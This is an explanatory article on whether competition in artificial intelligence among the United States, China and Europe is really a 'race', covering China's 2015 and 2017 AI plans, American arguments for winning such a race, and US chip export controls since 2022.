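# The AI race between the United States, China and Europe: whether the description is accurate, and what it does to safety and cooperation

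## What people mean by an AI race

"AI race" is a common name for the competition to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI), especially between the United States and China. Politicians and company executives use the term when arguing about power plants, chip exports and regulation. Specialists dispute whether it is accurate. In *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), a podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings, the host played a clip of US Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". He then asked two technology policy specialists, Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman, whether it was a race. Both said no, though Edelman added that some people on each side do see a race and act accordingly.

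The phrase "AI race" covers at least four contests. Companies compete for customers and for the best model. States compete for the economic gains from AI. They also compete in AI weapons, and only this contest could be an arms race in the strict sense. Finally, some companies and perhaps some states want to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

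*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treated the military and corporate races separately. Governments have been vaguer about what winning would mean. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) distinguished three things officials might mean by it: military supremacy, economic supremacy, or a sphere of influence built on selective access to AI. The article judged that neither Washington nor Beijing had settled on one.

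### What makes a contest a race

In a race, at least two parties try to be first to reach the same goal, and the prize depends on the order in which they arrive. The American and Soviet race to the Moon fits this definition because a landing was a visible event and only one country could gain the prestige of being first. Electrification was not a race in this sense. Countries gained from electric power by wiring factories and homes over decades, and one country's gains did not reduce another's.

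| Contest | Parties trying to be first | Shared goal | Prize depends on order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electrification | Hardly | No end point | Little |
| Companies, for customers and the best model | Yes | Moves with every release | Weakly |
| States, for economic benefit | In part | No end point | In places, such as standards and chip-making |
| States, in weapons | Yes | No end point | Sometimes, in wartime |
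| AGI or superintelligence | Companies yes, states disputed | Yes, but blurred | Disputed |

### Customers and economies

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their competitors are competing to have the leading frontier model. Frontier models are the most capable in existence at a given time, and training and running them takes vast amounts of computing power, or compute. Chan cited estimates that American spending on data centres and computing would reach a trillion dollars or more in 2027.

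A lead in AI seldom decides the outcome, however. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out that the companies' rankings change from month to month, and that customers also choose on cost, speed and reliability. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google.

Followers have several ways to catch up. They can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, or build on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Sometimes they only need to know that a method works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, but did not explain how it had built it. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same kind. Arbel and Tokson infer that a leader who speeds up may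 cause competitors to speed up too. A few episodes are weak evidence for a general rule, and Arbel and Tokson concede that there are strong arguments on both sides about whether AI companies can build lasting market positions.

The contest between national economies looks more like electrification, a comparison the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2021) makes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. Scharre notes that between 1830 and 1890, Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per head, while Russia, which industrialised late, managed 7 percent. By 1900 Europe held 62 percent of world manufacturing and China 6 percent, down from about a third in 1790. There was no finish line, but the countries that industrialised slowly still suffered badly. The gap came from diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use across an economy, rather than from its invention. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum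 (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a race has a defined goal state, so "there is no GDP race".

Arriving first does matter in parts of this contest. Arbel and Tokson themselves name extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits on chips, as a field where leaders have stayed ahead for decades, because the advantage rests on factories, capital and know-how that nobody can copy from a paper. Export controls, legal limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making tools abroad, here mainly to China, affect this kind of advantage. Arriving first may also matter for technical standards. America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's 2025 strategy, argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. Edelman recalls American security officials despairing over 5G mobile networks, which the United States rolled out widely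 while relying on foreign hardware. He blames standards, manufacturing and a lack of investment when it mattered, so even there the outcome depended on more than arriving first.

### Weapons

Scholars of international relations use "arms race" more narrowly than politicians do. In a 2019 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Heather Roff argued that the label is inaccurate for AI and potentially dangerous. The journal's editors added that AI is many technologies and that most of its uses are probably not military. Scharre built on Roff's argument, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon like a missile or a tank.

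Scharre then applied a formal definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 described an arms race as simultaneous, abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more nations, driven by their rivalry and not by domestic forces. The nations must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 percent and as high as 25. Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions on capabilities and defence policies, but found that they do not meet the one on spending. Bloomberg Government had put American military spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. Private investment was far larger, but most of it had nothing to do with arms.

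Not everyone agreed. Crispin Rovere titled a 2020 article "Explained: The Artificial Intelligence Race is an Arms Race", which CSET's *Mainframes*, a Georgetown University study of how people talk about AI, lists among the contributions to the debate. The figures have also changed. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share of defence spending at roughly 1 percent and spoke of an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the military that learns to use the technology. In October 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). That would equal almost 5 percent of the roughly $1,073 billion defence request in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

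The comparison is rough, because drones are a different category from AI research and a request is not an appropriation. Even so, the 0.7 percent figure does not describe 2026. The rest of Wallace's test is harder to meet. The committee called its recommendation the largest annual investment of its kind in American history after inflation, but it justified the money by citing several adversaries, and munitions, ships and missile defence as well as drones. The test also requires figures for two countries, and these cover only the United States.

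Scharre himself describes military AI as a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind. If one army lets machines decide faster than people can, its rival may feel forced to do the same, even if the machines decide badly, and both end up with less control over a war. Scharre concedes that this resembles an arms race in the looser sense biologists use, in which predator and prey keep adapting to each other without either gaining. States can sometimes escape such a dilemma by agreement, if they can verify that each is keeping its word. Verification is harder for AI because inspectors can't count software the way they count ships or missiles.

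Scharre also sees a danger of a race to the bottom, in which competitors each lower their safety standards because the others might. As an example of haste, he cites the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft whose developers were under schedule pressure and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. That hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The pressure came from a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so the case is stronger evidence that skipping tests is dangerous than that rivalry leads people to skip them.

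### AGI and superintelligence

The contest to build AGI or superintelligence is the most like a race, because the prize might go to whoever comes first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say an actor races to AGI if its decisions about advanced AI are driven primarily by the wish to get there before others. They define the finish line as a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals lastingly, rather than AGI itself. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, could turn a small head start into such a lead. Arbel and Tokson doubt this. They expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the bottlenecks, which would give rivals time to catch up.

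People can cite the atomic bomb on either side of the argument about whether being first matters. Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, observes that the Second World War would have gone differently had Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union built the bomb first. It is much less clear that coming second or third mattered during the Cold War. On this view, the value of being first depends both on how powerful the technology is and on whether the rivals are already fighting for survival.

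It may be hard to tell when anyone has built AGI. Edelman says that no memo will announce it, and that one could argue a form of it already exists. Sarah Kreps, a contributor to RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), sees the danger in the period before AGI, when governments cannot be sure how close a rival is.

Some writers also question whether China is racing toward the same goal as American laboratories. Chan describes those laboratories as racing one another to AGI, while China's government and most of its companies concentrate on applying AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage arguing that "[a] race needs at least two competitors trying to win" and that the existing AGI race is mainly between companies based in the United States. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall,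 Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Edelman, however, thinks Americans use race talk more to justify policies they already have, while a sense of racing is "more baked into the dynamic in China", though the goal there is to apply AI.

People can race as fast as they can, and say so, even when the prize may not be worth having and going fast is not clearly good even for them. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares the situation to chess champions playing aggressively in what may not be a tournament.

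### The race and the talk of a race

Race framing means describing AI development as a race, whether or not it is one. The belief that there is a race can have effects even if it is false. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) assessed the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They saw some basis for the narrative because companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitions for global leadership. Scharre argued in Foreign Affairs (2019) that the real danger for each country was a perceived race that would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems, rather than falling behind.

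Later writers have explained how talk of a race could produce one. Arbel and Tokson argue that each country's investment looks like aggressive intent to the other, so race framing can create a security dilemma where none existed. In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) compared official statements and online discussion in the United States and China. They found that officials cite a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof of the race. When DeepSeek did well with chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with export controls, American officials saw a gap in the controls to close, while Chinese state media saw proof that the controls had failed. A study of texts can show how people use the race argument, but not how much they would have spent without it, so that part of the question raised in 2018 remains open.

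*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviewed 62 academic publications and found that the terms "arms race" and "cold war", unlike "competition", cast the other country as a security threat that calls for exceptional measures. Critics in that literature recall that American officials based Cold War policy on a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" that turned out to be fictional.

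The phrase spread as follows:

- **2017:** Vladimir Putin said that the leader in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and China published a plan to lead the field by 2030.
- **2018:** *Wired* ran "The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All", to which He and Heeks trace that term.
- **2019:** The presidential candidate Andrew Yang warned in a debate of "potentially losing the AI arms race to China", as Pascal and Hwang (2019) recount in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*.
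- **2024:** A commission advising the US Congress proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI.
- **January 2025:** Senator Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling DeepSeek's new model AI's "Sputnik moment".
- **July 2025:** The White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan.
- **September 2026:** President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a Chinese state magazine ran a commentary questioning the metaphor, Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026).

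## China's plans of 2015 and 2017

People who say that China is in an AI race often cite its plan of July 2017, in which the government committed to leading the field by 2030. Two broader plans from 2015 gave AI a much smaller role. Comparing them with the 2017 plan helps show which parts of it were new and which were ordinary official language.

### Made in China 2025 and Internet Plus

The State Council, China's cabinet, set out a ten-year programme for manufacturing in *Made in China 2025* (2015). It called Chinese industry "large but not strong" and described a "two-way squeeze" from developed countries that were rebuilding their factories and developing countries that were attracting production. China was to join the strong manufacturing countries by 2025 and reach their middle ranks by 2035 and their front ranks by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic.

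The ten sectors were information technology (including chips), machine tools and robots, aerospace, ships and offshore equipment, railways, cleaner vehicles, electrical equipment, farm machinery, new materials, and medicines and medical devices. The State Council also set self-sufficiency targets, under which Chinese suppliers were to provide 40 percent of "core basic components and key basic materials" by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025.

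The 2015 plan hardly mentions AI. Development Solutions' *China's '1+N' funding strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a study for the European Commission, considers AI central to the plan's aim of merging information technology with industry, but notes that the plan does not mention AI explicitly. The State Council named neural networks once, beside quantum computing, in a passage on communications equipment. It wrote far more about robots and "smart manufacturing", so it treated machine intelligence mostly as a way to run factories better.

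Analysts disagree about which of the plan's aims matters most. The Diplomat (2025) describes it mainly as a way to avoid the middle-income trap, in which a country's growth stalls before its companies can compete with those of rich countries. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises American legislators, emphasises moving advanced technology, production and research to China and supporting advances in defence. The text supports both descriptions, since the State Council wrote about productivity and pollution as well as closer ties between military and civilian industry.

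Two months later the State Council issued its opinions on "Internet Plus", a campaign to bring the internet into farming, energy, public services and other parts of the economy. AI was the eleventh item, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy*. The goals for 2018 were modest. AI technologies and the capacity to turn them into products were to "strengthen clearly", according to DigiChina's English version, *State Council Guiding Opinions Concerning Vigorously Moving Forward the "Internet Plus" Plan* (2015).

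In May 2016 China followed with a three-year plan devoted to AI, which CSET translated as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. The plan's goals for 2018 were international parity in technology and a market on the scale of 100 billion yuan.

### The plan of July 2017

The State Council released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. Rogier Creemers, Graham Webster, Paul Triolo and Elsa Kania, all specialists on China, translated it within two weeks as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). It has three steps, each with a technological goal and a minimum size for the industry:

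| By | Technological goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with globally advanced levels | 150 billion yuan ($22.5 billion) | 1 trillion yuan ($151 billion) |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications world-leading | 400 billion yuan ($60 billion) | 5 trillion yuan ($754 billion) |
| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications world-leading | 1 trillion yuan ($151 billion) | 10 trillion yuan ($1.5 trillion) |

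The dollar figures come from Ding (2018), *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, an early and detailed study of the plan from the University of Oxford. Ding explains that the money targets measure gross output, which is an industry's total sales, including sales to other industries. They therefore don't measure government spending or profit. Gross output is also larger than an industry's contribution to GDP, because a chip is counted once when its maker sells it and again when the robot containing it is sold.

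China was also to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, in DigiChina's translation. The Chinese adjective, *zhuyao*, can mean "main" or "major", and Chinese has no articles, so a translator must choose between "the primary centre" and "a major centre", which would leave room for others. Development Solutions chose "a world leader and global centre". The phrase for "world-leading" describes a level that several countries could reach, and in China Justice Observer's *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017), China is "generally" to reach it. Ding nevertheless reads the three steps as catching up, becoming one of the leaders, and then achieving primacy. The State Council's references to building a "first-mover advantage" and "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology" give some support to this stronger reading.

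Defence is one of the plan's six main tasks. The State Council wanted AI to support military command, war-gaming and equipment, and wanted civilian researchers to join defence projects. The plan covers this in a single paragraph, while its tasks for the economy and society range from self-driving cars and parcel sorting to courts and care for the elderly. But the length of a passage in a public document is a poor guide to military effort. Development Solutions lists three military or civil-military bodies among the 15 in the office set up to carry out the plan. The State Council also wanted AI for domestic control, writing that it could promptly detect "group cognition and psychological changes" and play an "irreplaceable role" in maintaining social stability.

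The State Council set a separate timetable for law and ethics. China was to have ethical norms and rules in some areas by 2020, a first set of AI laws and regulations by 2025, and a fuller set by 2030. The State Council also asked for a code of conduct for designers and for research on civil and criminal liability, privacy, and ways to trace who is responsible when a system causes harm. By 2025, China was also to be able to assess and control AI "security". The Chinese word, *anquan*, also means "safety".

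The State Council planned for international cooperation, some of which was a means of competing. It promised to take an active part in the global governance of AI and to study shared problems such as "robot alienation", which apparently means machines that no longer serve human purposes. It invited foreign companies to open research centres in China and encouraged Chinese companies to buy or invest in foreign ones. It also wanted Chinese companies to lead in writing international standards.

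### How such a plan works

The 2017 plan gives no total for spending and assigns the main role in investment to the market. *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), from the American think tank MacroPolo, calls it a "wish list". In English, the plan's strategic goals take up 530 words and its list of tasks 6,704, with entries as specific as maritime robots and smart fisheries. Local officials choose the items that suit their district, partly because success may help their careers. They can offer subsidies, buy AI products for public services, or host trials.

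MacroPolo contrasts this with China's high-speed railways. Central officials designed the network, state-owned companies largely built it, and it cost about $360 billion over a decade. In AI, private companies had the expertise, so the government had to attract them. MacroPolo's example is a development zone in Nanjing that put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into a venture fund for AI. Shanghai offered up to 100 million yuan to major projects, according to the local news site Shine (2018). MacroPolo expected tens of billions of dollars in waste and corruption, and thought that central and local officials accepted this in exchange for growth.

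Ministries also competed over AI. Within six months of the 2017 plan's release, the national science foundation had published AI research priorities and the economic planning agency had announced its own AI megaproject, according to The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018). Four agencies had shared responsibility for the 2016 plan. The 2017 plan put the implementation office inside one of them, the Ministry of Science and Technology, and Ding notes that it left out the other three. The industry ministry, one of those three, published its own three-year AI plan in December 2017. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* by Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), Triolo and Webster describe the science ministry as a waning institution that was using AI to stay relevant. They attribute some of the plan's ambition to competition among officials in Beijing.

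Local governments and companies were also active before the plan existed. Ding cites Tianjin, which announced a $5 billion AI fund a month earlier. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) reports that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily "well before the government set targets".

The central government's own spending on AI research was modest at first. It set up a national AI megaproject to run until 2030. Development Solutions found that the 2018 round offered 870 million yuan (about $130 million) for up to 39 projects, an average of about $3 million each. The Nanjing fund was nine times as large as that round. In May 2020 a science ministry official said that investment in the first two batches of key projects had come to 1 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China invests big in developing new generation AI-techs* (2020).

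These sums leave out other sources of funding. South China Morning Post's *Here's what China is doing to boost its artificial intelligence capabilities* reported 2.73 billion yuan from the central budget for at least eight AI-related research projects over six months. The national science foundation, the military and local funds also spent money, and a separate national fund for chips had raised more than $20 billion by the time of Ding's study. The megaproject's funding therefore doesn't show how much China spent on AI in total, but its size suggests that the plan did not begin as a centrally funded crash programme.

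Calling the plans a wish list can understate Beijing's control. MacroPolo itself makes exceptions for AI chips and military projects, which Beijing directed more closely. The State Council also ordered departments to divide up the tasks, set schedules and report progress every year. Beijing still issues plans that set a general direction. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* describes the AI+ initiative of 2025 as a high-level roadmap for ministries to implement, and DigiChina's *Forum* calls the five-year plan of 2026 an "orienting document".

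### Why the plan came in 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The game comes from China, where interest was intense. Ding reports that two professors who had advised on the 2017 plan called the match a "Sputnik moment" for officials, the phrase Americans later used about DeepSeek. The month after the match, Chinese military thinkers held a workshop on what it implied for command decisions. When AlphaGo later played the Chinese champion Ke Jie, the government stopped the media from covering it.

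The Obama administration published the first of three reports on AI in October 2016. Some analysts noticed similarities between these reports and the Chinese plan, and concluded that the plan's drafters knew the reports well. Ding thinks it is reasonable to believe that American strategy partly inspired the plan, but warns that American readers may read their own country's approach into it.

The order of events gives these explanations some support. In July 2016, four months after the match, the government announced 15 scientific megaprojects for the period to 2030, but it did not add AI to them until February 2017, after the American reports. This order doesn't show which event mattered more, and officials had other reasons to act. The 2016 AI plan was already under way, and the State Council's text emphasizes slower growth, an ageing population and pressure on the environment. *China's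 AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces the top leadership's close attention to AI to 2017 and finds that its policy has since alternated between promoting growth and keeping control.

### How Washington read it

The American government was already worried when the plan was released. Shine's *China eyes AI leadership globally* reported at the time that Washington was about to examine foreign investments, including those in AI, more closely. According to MacroPolo, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, cited the plan as proof that China threatened to overtake the United States. Senior American officers and AI entrepreneurs treated it as evidence that their country was falling behind in a new "space race". James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the South China Morning Post that "money and a plan will beat no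 money and no plan" when the White House called technology executives to a meeting on AI.

*Is China Taking the Lead in AI?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reported that Ding thought the alarm might be overblown. Ding built an index of national AI potential from four inputs: chips, data, research and the commercial sector. China scored 17 and the United States 33, and China was ahead only in data. The two countries would be level only if data counted more than four times as much as each of the other inputs. Ding called the index a first attempt, and because it measured inputs in 2018, it could not show who would be ahead later. It showed that American fears concerned China's ambition more than its capabilities at the time.

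Chinese officials studied American strategy papers before writing their plan, and if Ding is right, those papers influenced it. Americans then cited the plan as a reason for a stronger strategy of their own.

### Targets and results

Ding cites an estimate by the market research firm iiMedia that China's AI industry produced 10 billion yuan in 2016 and would produce about 15 billion in 2017. To meet the 2020 output target, the industry had to grow tenfold in three years. In July 2023 China's industry ministry put the core AI industry at 500 billion yuan, so by official count China passed the 2025 target about two years early.

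That would be more than thirty times iiMedia's figure for 2017. Much of the growth was no doubt real, but the two figures come from different sources and may not cover the same things. Ding found the line between core and related industries "fuzzy". Core AI seems to mean general-purpose work such as deep learning, chips and computer vision, while smart cars, wearable devices and robots count as related. Statisticians could therefore raise the core figure by reclassifying a carmaker's software. The 2016 plan had the same problem. It aimed for a market of around 100 billion yuan by 2018, ten times iiMedia's estimate for 2016. The planners either expected extraordinary growth or were counting more than iiMedia did. The 5 trillion yuan target for related industries is even harder to check, because almost any industry that uses AI could count.

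Most of the technological targets for 2020 and 2025 are so vague that China could hardly miss them. The 2016 plan set a goal of international parity by 2018, and the 2017 plan set the same goal for 2020, but neither defines parity. The 2017 plan's goal for 2025 was for "some technologies and applications" to be world-leading. The State Council wrote in the same plan that China already led the world in voice and visual recognition, which would mean it had met this target eight years early. "Major breakthroughs in basic theories" would be a harder target to meet, but the plan doesn't say how to measure them. DeepSeek's reasoning model is good evidence that China had reached the leading group by 2025, but weaker evidence that it led, because OpenAI's o1 came first.

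AI was also to become "the main driving force" of industrial upgrading by 2025. The East Asian Institute's *China's AI Takes Off* (2026) finds that Chinese AI has moved from pilot projects to use across the economy. Calling it the main driving force, however, would require separating its effect from those of cheap capital, exports and older kinds of automation. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, likewise asks how anyone would know whether the newest plans had worked.

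The target for laws, a first set of regulations by 2025, is easier. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes Beijing as leading the way in regulation, with rules for algorithms and chatbots. Those rules meet the target, though it does not specify how well they should work.

Made in China 2025 has a mixed record. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (2025) found that newer Chinese companies had taken market share from established foreign ones in all the targeted sectors. In most of those sectors, however, it found that Chinese companies generally lagged behind foreign competitors in worldwide revenue, market share and the most advanced technology. It also found that China still depended on foreign companies for the most advanced technology in a few key areas, and that industrial upgrading had sometimes increased its need for specialised imports.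 The 70 percent target is hard to assess because the State Council left the list of components and materials to a separate catalogue. A single average would also hide dependence on a few essential parts, since a factory that makes 95 percent of its parts can still stop for lack of the rest.

Even where China met a target, the plan may not have been the cause. Triolo and Webster predicted in 2017 that Chinese companies would be among the world leaders in several uses of AI by 2030, and added that a government plan might not be the deciding factor.

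### A bid for supremacy or a development plan

Two of the plan's translators interpreted it differently. According to Kania, China's leaders saw technological innovation, and AI above all, as a core part of international competition, and China might surpass the United States. Creemers wrote that the plan mainly addressed domestic concerns, such as the cost of healthcare for an ageing population, city transport and the conduct of civil servants, and that it would be an error to see it merely as a "ploy for world domination". Creemers also wrote that the plan was "not a moonshot", because it had no single clear objective.

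Kania's reading has strong support in the text, where the State Council states its ambition openly. It described AI as "a new focus of international competition" and told the country to seize the strategic initiative. It also linked AI to national defence throughout and set a date by which China should lead.

But much of this language also appears in the plans of 2015. In Made in China 2025, the State Council wanted to "seize the commanding heights" of competition in manufacturing, which included tractors and combine harvesters. In the Internet Plus opinions, it wanted to lead a new scientific and technological revolution and to develop by leaps. Officials use these phrases about so many industries that they are weak evidence of any special intention for AI. Officials can still mean them, though. Those who wrote this way about manufacturing in 2015 supported Chinese companies that then gained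 ground in every sector the officials had chosen.

The plan's goals are better evidence than its phrasing. The plan never names the United States. It sets levels for China to reach by certain dates, and apart from a general wish for a "first-mover advantage", it does not make success depend on reaching them before anyone else. It also does not set AGI as a goal. The closest it comes is one item in a long list of research topics, on systems combining people and machines whose learning and reflection would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels".

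The evidence therefore favours Creemers on what kind of document this is, and Kania on how ambitious it was. It is a development plan with a serious military component, from a government that wanted China to be a leader in AI, and perhaps the leader. Americans had good reason to see it as a challenge to their position, but much less reason to infer that China was racing to build AGI first.

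## The case that the United States must win

Many Americans read China's 2017 plan as a bid for supremacy, and some concluded that the United States has to win. They argue that AI will decide which countries are rich and which have the strongest armed forces, and that the first country to reach a certain level of AI may be able to keep its lead. They also argue that a world led by an authoritarian state would be worse than one led by a democracy. In their view, the United States should therefore develop AI quickly at home and deny China the means of catching up.

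### The argument and its authors

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who studies wars between rising and established powers, warned in *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* (2019) that China was already a peer competitor in commercial and military AI. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and Eric Schmidt chaired, wrote in its *Final Report* (2021) that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". It recommended raising annual federal spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion by 2026, staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips, and persuading the Netherlands and Japan to withhold from China the machines that print the most advanced ones.

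The commissioners expected AI to improve logistics, intelligence work, cyberattacks and weapons, and thought the gains would add up even without AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based his case far more on AI crossing a single threshold. "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage," he wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He drew a comparison with the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with far better technology destroyed a large Iraqi army in a ground war of about a hundred hours. If AI can do decades of research in a few years, he reasoned, a lead of a year or two could be as decisive. On the economic advantage, the blogger Zvi explains in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that once AI can do most labour, a country's compute matters to its economy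 much as its workforce does today.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" (quoted in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*) and offer a share of the benefits to countries that joined.

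In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips and arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both countries would have such AI, and China might pull ahead militarily by putting more of its talent and money into weapons. If it could not, the United States and its allies would have the technology to themselves for a while. Amodei was unsure how long that would last, but thought AI's ability to improve AI might turn a temporary lead into a durable one.

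The claim about authoritarian rule has a serious basis. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police who would obey them, and some have fallen when those people refused. A ruler with obedient machines would not face that risk. But the same reasoning applies to the winner's own government. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, writes in RAND's collection that if AI conferred godlike powers, no accountability mechanism would be secure enough "to trust even one's own government or leaders with them". He cites research on how company heads, officials or officers might use AI to stage a coup. Courts, elections and a free press probably make abuse less likely in a democracy. That is a reason to prefer a democratic winner, but it is little reason to be comfortable with any winner that powerful.

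Aschenbrenner also argued that a large lead would make AI development safer. A country far enough ahead could "cash in" part of its lead by pausing to check that its systems were under control, but a country only weeks ahead would not risk a pause. He took the danger seriously, asking in the same chapter whether "we manage to avoid self-destruction along the way".

This part of the case is the most likely to persuade people who fear AI itself, but it depends on how the leader gets its lead. Slowing a rival down adds time, while speeding up at home brings the dangerous systems closer and adds time only if the leader later stops to use its lead. The leader must also know roughly how far ahead it is and be willing to give up some of that lead. Amodei himself called for a slowdown in 2026.

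### From argument to policy

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, adopted the strongest version of this case in November 2024. It proposed a Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). The commissioners wanted long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for AI purchases. The original Manhattan Project had a definite product, a bomb, but it may be hard to tell when anyone has built AGI.

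America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is broader. President Trump's opening statement called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan lists more than 90 actions under three headings: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Much of the first concerns regulation:

- **Federal rules:** Agencies were to find, revise or repeal rules that held AI back, and to review the Federal Trade Commission's earlier investigations for any that did so.
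- **State laws:** Agencies that fund AI were to consider a state's AI laws when awarding money, and to limit funding if those laws might make it less effective. The plan also said Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws that did not unduly restrict innovation.
- **Data centres:** The administration wanted exemptions from environmental review and faster permits for data centres and the power they need.
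- **Government purchases:** Agencies were to buy language models only from developers whose systems were "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

The plan supported some safety work. The White House acknowledged that researchers poorly understood the inner workings of frontier models, and asked for research on interpreting and controlling them. It also wanted a Commerce Department centre to test frontier models for national security risks, including whether they could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But these were mostly research and testing programmes, and the plan set no level of danger at which a company would have to stop.

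The plan also took two conflicting approaches to China. The White House wanted to export complete American AI packages, from chips to models and applications, to keep other countries from turning to Chinese suppliers. It also wanted tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and suggested building location checks into advanced chips to catch smuggling.

### Two ideas of winning

Some people in this camp want the United States to reach AGI before China. Others want the world to run on American chips and models, much as it runs on American operating systems. The two aims often support the same policies, such as building more power plants and selling chips and models to close allies. But they support opposite policies toward China, and often toward countries that trade heavily with both powers.

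| Question | If the aim is to reach AGI first | If the aim is to have the world run on American technology |
|---|---|---|
| Sell advanced chips to China? | No, because they train a rival's models | Yes, some, so that Chinese developers stay with American chips and software |
| Build data centres abroad? | Only where the chips are secure | Widely, before Chinese companies do |
| Publish model weights? | Not those of the best models | Yes, good and cheap ones |
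| What would count as losing? | China builds AGI first | Other countries build on Chinese chips and models |

The dispute over chip sales is partly a dispute about AGI, although officials seldom put it that way. If a decisive lead will arrive within a few years, market share in 2035 hardly matters, and every chip sold to China is a mistake. If AI instead spreads gradually, as electricity did, refusing to sell gives Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, a protected market in which to improve.

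American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models has strengthened the concern about adoption. In November 2026 the chairmen of two House committees compared these models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American phone carriers had bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later had to pay to remove. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. The chairmen saw Beijing's support for open models as a strategy to make other countries dependent. If they are right, China could win without building the most capable model.

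### Export controls since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began the current controls in October 2022, restricting sales to China of tools for making advanced chips and of AI chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the power but had slower links. DeepSeek trained one of its best-known models on H800s. In October 2023 BIS changed the thresholds to cover those chips too. BIS later cited as the reason China's "military-civil fusion strategy", the use of civilian technology by its armed forces. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has much less computing power but fast memory, so it suits running models better than training them.

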